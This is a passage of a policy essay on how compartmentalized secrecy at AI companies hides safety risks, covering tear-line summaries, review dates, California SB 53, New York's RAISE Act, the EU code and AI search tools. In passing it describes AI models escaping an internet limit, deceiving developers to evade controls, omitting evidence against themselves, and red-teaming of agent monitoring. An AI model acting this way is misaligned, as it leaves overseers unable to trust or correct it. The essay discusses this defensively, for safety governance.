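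Few companies had publicly given anyone this job when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Most of the policies also didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so some may have had better arrangements in practice. But if an accident happens, outsiders will find it hard to tell who was supposed to see the whole risk.

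Access and a job title are still not enough. After 2001 the United States created the National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts could search many agencies' databases. On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned an American embassy about him, and the agencies had other evidence of a plot involving a Nigerian in Yemen. A White House review concluded that analysts had access to the information but had not connected it. No one had clear responsibility for following the lead to the end. An integrator at an AI company similarly needs specific questions to settle before each release, such as which safety tests depend on the model's written reasoning and whether anything in its training makes that reasoning unreliable.

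### A rescue plan that no outsider checked

On 24 April 1980, American forces tried to rescue 53 hostages from Tehran. They sent eight helicopters to a refuelling site in the Iranian desert and needed six to continue. Only five arrived in working order, so the commanders called off the mission. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight servicemen died.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six senior officers, led by the retired admiral James Holloway, to find out what had gone wrong. The Holloway report, published that August, concluded that secrecy had prevented any qualified group of independent experts from testing the plan. The Joint Chiefs had reviewed it themselves, without the staff who normally helped them. The Holloway group thought planners without the same constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters.

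Secrecy also divided what people knew about the weather. The forecasters knew that clouds of suspended dust might form over the Iranian desert. But to keep the mission secret, the planners had cut the usual direct contact between forecasters and pilots, so the pilots had no warning of the dust they flew into. One pilot who turned back told Holloway's group that he would probably have gone on if he had known that the weather at the refuelling site was clear. His helicopter might have been the sixth that the mission needed.

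The secrecy worked, since Iran's government apparently didn't learn about the raid until Washington announced it. The mission might also have failed later for other reasons. But the planners could have had an independent review with only a modest increase in the risk of a leak. At the illustrative rate above, admitting five reviewers for a whole year would add at most 2.5 percentage points to that risk. They could also have let the forecasters speak to the pilots, who already knew about the mission. An AI company that excludes safety reviewers from its most secret project makes the same mistake where the consequences are greatest.

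### Tear-line summaries

Intelligence agencies sometimes write a secret report with a line across it. Above the line is everything the agency knows, including how it found out. Below the line is a version that an official can tear off and give to readers with lower clearance. An AI company could do the same with a hazardous finding. It could tell its engineers that a model can help with a dangerous task and which safeguards must stay on, while keeping the test itself among the people who ran it.

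Readers of the lower half cannot judge what is missing. METR's 2025 review shows one remedy. Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. Most concerned details of training, data filtering and unfinished research, which METR thought would be of little public benefit. But METR found that the missing information about how two newer models differed from earlier ones mattered to its conclusions. It recommended a summary of that information, and Anthropic added some of it to the public report.

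Even an accurate summary may not persuade anyone. On 7 March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and American officials also warned the Russian government privately. President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as an attempt to intimidate Russia. On 22 March, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal their evidence without exposing a source, so the people they warn have to decide whether to trust them. The problem is smaller inside a company, because a sceptical manager can send someone with clearance to check the original evidence.

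Some risks can't be conveyed in a summary. If a danger exists only in a mismatch between two teams' work, as with the connectors, neither team has a warning to put below the line, so someone has to compare the details of both. If the conclusion is itself the secret, as it may be for a design that hides a model's reasoning, better wording won't help, and the company has to decide who may read it.

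Summaries work best for a danger that one team already understands. Whoever writes the summary should state how strong the evidence is and what would change the conclusion, so that a reader who holds a missing fact can recognize that it matters. The training engineer in the opening example would have a reason to speak up if she read "safe to deploy if the written reasoning is reliable", but not if she read only "safe to deploy".

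### Telling people what could hurt them

American workplace rules let a chemical manufacturer keep an ingredient's identity off the safety data sheet as a trade secret, but the sheet must still describe the ingredient's properties and effects. In a medical emergency, the manufacturer must immediately tell the treating doctor or nurse what the ingredient is, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. In other cases, health professionals and workers can learn the ingredient's identity by explaining in writing why they need it and agreeing to keep it confidential.

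These rules require the warning, so the worker doesn't have to know what to ask. They also allow for people who may need more than a warning. A worker handling the substance may need to know only that it damages the lungs, but a doctor may need to know exactly what it is.

An AI company could apply the same rule to anyone who works with a model or whom its tests might affect. An administrator about to give the model standing permission to change code needs to know that it once got around a limit on its internet access. A contractor who rates its answers needs to know whether its usual filters are off. Neither needs to know how the company trained the model. The company can't warn every website that an agent might attack, but it can warn a host it has already identified as a target.

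A duty to disclose fails if the company doesn't recognize the hazard. The Army's officers at Oak Ridge believed the plant was safe, so such a duty would not have helped until someone who understood slow neutrons inspected it. Warnings can also become so vague that people ignore them. A notice that "models may behave unexpectedly" would satisfy a loosely written rule without helping the administrator. It is better if the people who receive a warning state what they will do differently, as the staff at Oak Ridge in effect did when they made their own calculations.

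The duty is hardest to apply to secrets about architecture, because the property that endangers people may also interest competitors. Even then, the company can tell its staff not to treat the model's written reasoning as evidence that the model behaved well. This warning might hint at a secret, but at the illustrative rate, giving it to a few dozen people who rely on that reasoning would do modest harm compared with letting them rely on it wrongly.

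### A name, a reason and a review date

An American official who classifies a document must mark it with their identity, the reason and a date or event for declassification. If the official can't set an earlier date, the default is ten years, though it can be 25 for some information. A company could keep the same record for every compartment that withholds information about a model's behaviour, adding who asked for access and who refused it. An investigator could then find the decision and judge it by the reasons given at the time.

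The record doesn't prevent excessive secrecy. Officials can copy a standard reason onto every document, and extending a deadline is easier than defending a disclosure that later causes harm. Reviews work better if the person who imposed the restriction has to argue for keeping it and someone else decides.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommended that AI companies store findings in time-stamped private repositories and set up review boards with members from both the safety and security teams. One of their reasons for caution is that a company can disclose a finding later but can't take a disclosure back. The company will only disclose later if someone reconsiders the decision, so the review date matters.

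A review date is also useful because secrets leak. If each of 100 people who know a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that it leaks within three years is 78%. A restriction that stays in place after a leak may protect nothing while still keeping colleagues from discussing a danger. Some reviews should follow events instead of dates, such as a model receiving new permissions or an incident showing that a test missed something. Hazardous findings may need to stay restricted for much longer than training methods, because a better method makes the old one worthless but a recipe for a weapon may stay dangerous.

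### What the law requires

By late 2026, California had a law in force on the risks of the most advanced AI models, New York had one that would take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union had a voluntary code for complying with its AI Act. All three concern how companies handle serious risks, but none uses the term "integrator".

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
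|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for staff who report | Explicit for staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents; general labour law protects others who report violations | None in the act | No retaliation, as part of a healthy risk culture |
| Reports on models used internally | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | A description of internal use in the report on each model |
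| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes that one has occurred or has good reason to believe so | "Without undue delay" |
| Responsibility inside the company | Large companies must publish how they govern these risks | The same, with named contacts for the regulator | Defined responsibilities at every level |

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,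 or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The office must limit access to these reports to staff with "a specific need to know". A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

The law also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports from the staff it covers. The company must give the person who reports monthly updates on the investigation, and it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. If the company followed this rule, directors could hardly claim that bad news couldn't reach them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to publish or send a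 required document, to report an incident or to follow the company's own safety policy. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

New York copied much of this. Its governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator and includes the same duty to justify redactions and keep the originals for five years. But it has no whistleblower protections for employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers removed them in an earlier amendment and that neither state's final law requires outside audits.

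New York's deadline may handle scattered knowledge better than California's. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" a serious incident, and a company whose employees each know only some of the facts can plausibly say it hasn't discovered anything. New York's 72 hours can also start when the company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a court added up what employees knew, as the Boston court did for the bank, the clock could start before any one of them had a reason to worry. No court has yet interpreted the phrase. New York's act also lets a company argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

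Both states define a serious incident narrowly. If a model injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and did so in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Many warning signs that a company would want to combine don't meet that standard.

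The European code covers responsibility in the most detail. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the code's commitment to define "clear responsibilities" for managing severe risks at every level of the company, give the people responsible appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) separates those who own a risk, such as heads of research, from those who oversee it, support and monitor its management, or provide independent assurance. A company can meet the measure by giving the support and monitoring role to a senior executive who does not run research or product development. That executive could be an integrator, though the code doesn't guarantee her access to every compartment.

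According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a healthy risk culture includes telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy, letting them challenge decisions and not retaliating against them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. But the independent experts who led the drafting of the code considered existing whistleblower protection limited and recommended a dedicated channel to the EU's AI Office, according to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

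The reports these rules require may still contain little information. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither California's law nor the European code specifies what companies must disclose about the models they use themselves. They suggest that companies state how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. The public would get a broad summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. A regulator that received comparable answers from several companies could notice a pattern that no single company could see.

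### An employee with one fragment

If the three people in the opening example worked in California, the tester would probably be a "covered employee" under SB 53, which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. The training engineer and the administrator probably wouldn't be, unless their duties included that work.

The law protects a covered employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law itself. The tester had found an innocent explanation and closed her case. The engineer knew that the model's written reasoning had become less reliable, which is not a specific danger until someone relies on it. Each could honestly conclude that the law didn't apply because each had only part of the evidence, just as three teams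 could each report "no concern" about a model that was probably flawed.

The second ground is more promising. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it. If the company has published a claim that it can detect sabotage by reading its model's reasoning, the engineer's one fact may be enough to show that the claim is misleading. She doesn't need to be a covered employee, because California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the act. The company could answer that it made the claim in good faith because whoever wrote it didn't know about the new method. But the law also requires the statement to have been "reasonable under the circumstances", and ignorance caused by the company's own compartments probably wouldn't be reasonable. The company's excuse shouldn't remove the engineer's protection,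 because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation.

AGORA's text protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. A company can't enforce a compartment agreement that forbids these disclosures. But the list doesn't include colleagues in another compartment, journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who compares notes with the next team to find out whether her fragment matters is therefore taking a risk at the stage when she needs help. The law also gives her no right to learn more.

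The European code's wording is better suited to workers who know only part of a risk. It asks signatories not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks, provided the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The engineer could meet that test without having worked out the danger, but the code is voluntary, so its protection is weaker than a right she could enforce in court.

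A company could close much of this gap by accepting reports that fall short of the legal standard, such as "the reasoning is less reliable since the last change, and I don't know who depends on it". The people who run its anonymous channel should have clearance for every compartment, or a quick way to reach an integrator who does. They might then be able to piece together several reports that are each useless alone, which nobody could do without that clearance.

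### AI tools that search everything

An AI tool could read far more internal documents than a human integrator. It could list every safety test that depends on a model's written reasoning, then check whether any training change had undermined those tests. Mythos 5 did similar work when it reviewed Anthropic's draft risk report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to show auditors directly.

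A tool avoids some failures of groups. It can read a fact that only one team knows, and disagreement from staff doesn't stop it from reporting that fact. But single agents with all the facts still chose wrongly about a fifth of the time in the HiddenBench tests, and a search can't find what nobody wrote down. The most important suspicions may exist only in conversation, particularly in a company whose staff fear that their messages will be used against them.

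The tool also increases the risk of leaks. If 1,000 employees can put any question to a tool that reads ten compartments, all 1,000 can in effect reach all ten secrets, even if the access lists exclude them. Stealing one employee's password would then be enough to reach all ten. The court filing in the OpenAI recorder case already alleges that the engineer prepared with the help of an internal AI tool.

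Even if the tool gives only yes-or-no answers, each revealing almost nothing, a patient user could piece together a secret, because twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. A company would need to limit the questions as well as the answers, record both, and have a person look for users who ask many questions around the same subject. That person might mistake a conscientious tester for a spy, as could also happen when a tester sends requests to many compartments.

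A safer arrangement is to let the tool read everything but answer only the integrators' questions. It could run those questions on a fixed schedule, on a system with no internet connection. Other employees could submit facts to it but not ask it questions. If it found a possible conflict, an integrator would check the original documents and decide whom to tell. The tool would then add only one place from which the secrets could leak, and that system would be closely guarded.

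That system might itself leak secrets. The sabotage risk report that METR reviewed in 2025 listed nine ways a model could cause serious harm, including leaks, and a tool with access to every compartment would have unusually good opportunities to leak. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A company should therefore assume that its controls on such a tool have weaknesses too.

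It should also avoid using a model to search for evidence against itself. The model could hide a problem by leaving it out of the results, and an integrator who saw nothing alarming would have no reason to open the original files. An older model whose behaviour people understand better is a safer choice, even if it misses more. The integrators can test it by planting known conflicts in different compartments and counting how many it finds. They can also read some of the files it passed over to learn what it tends to miss.
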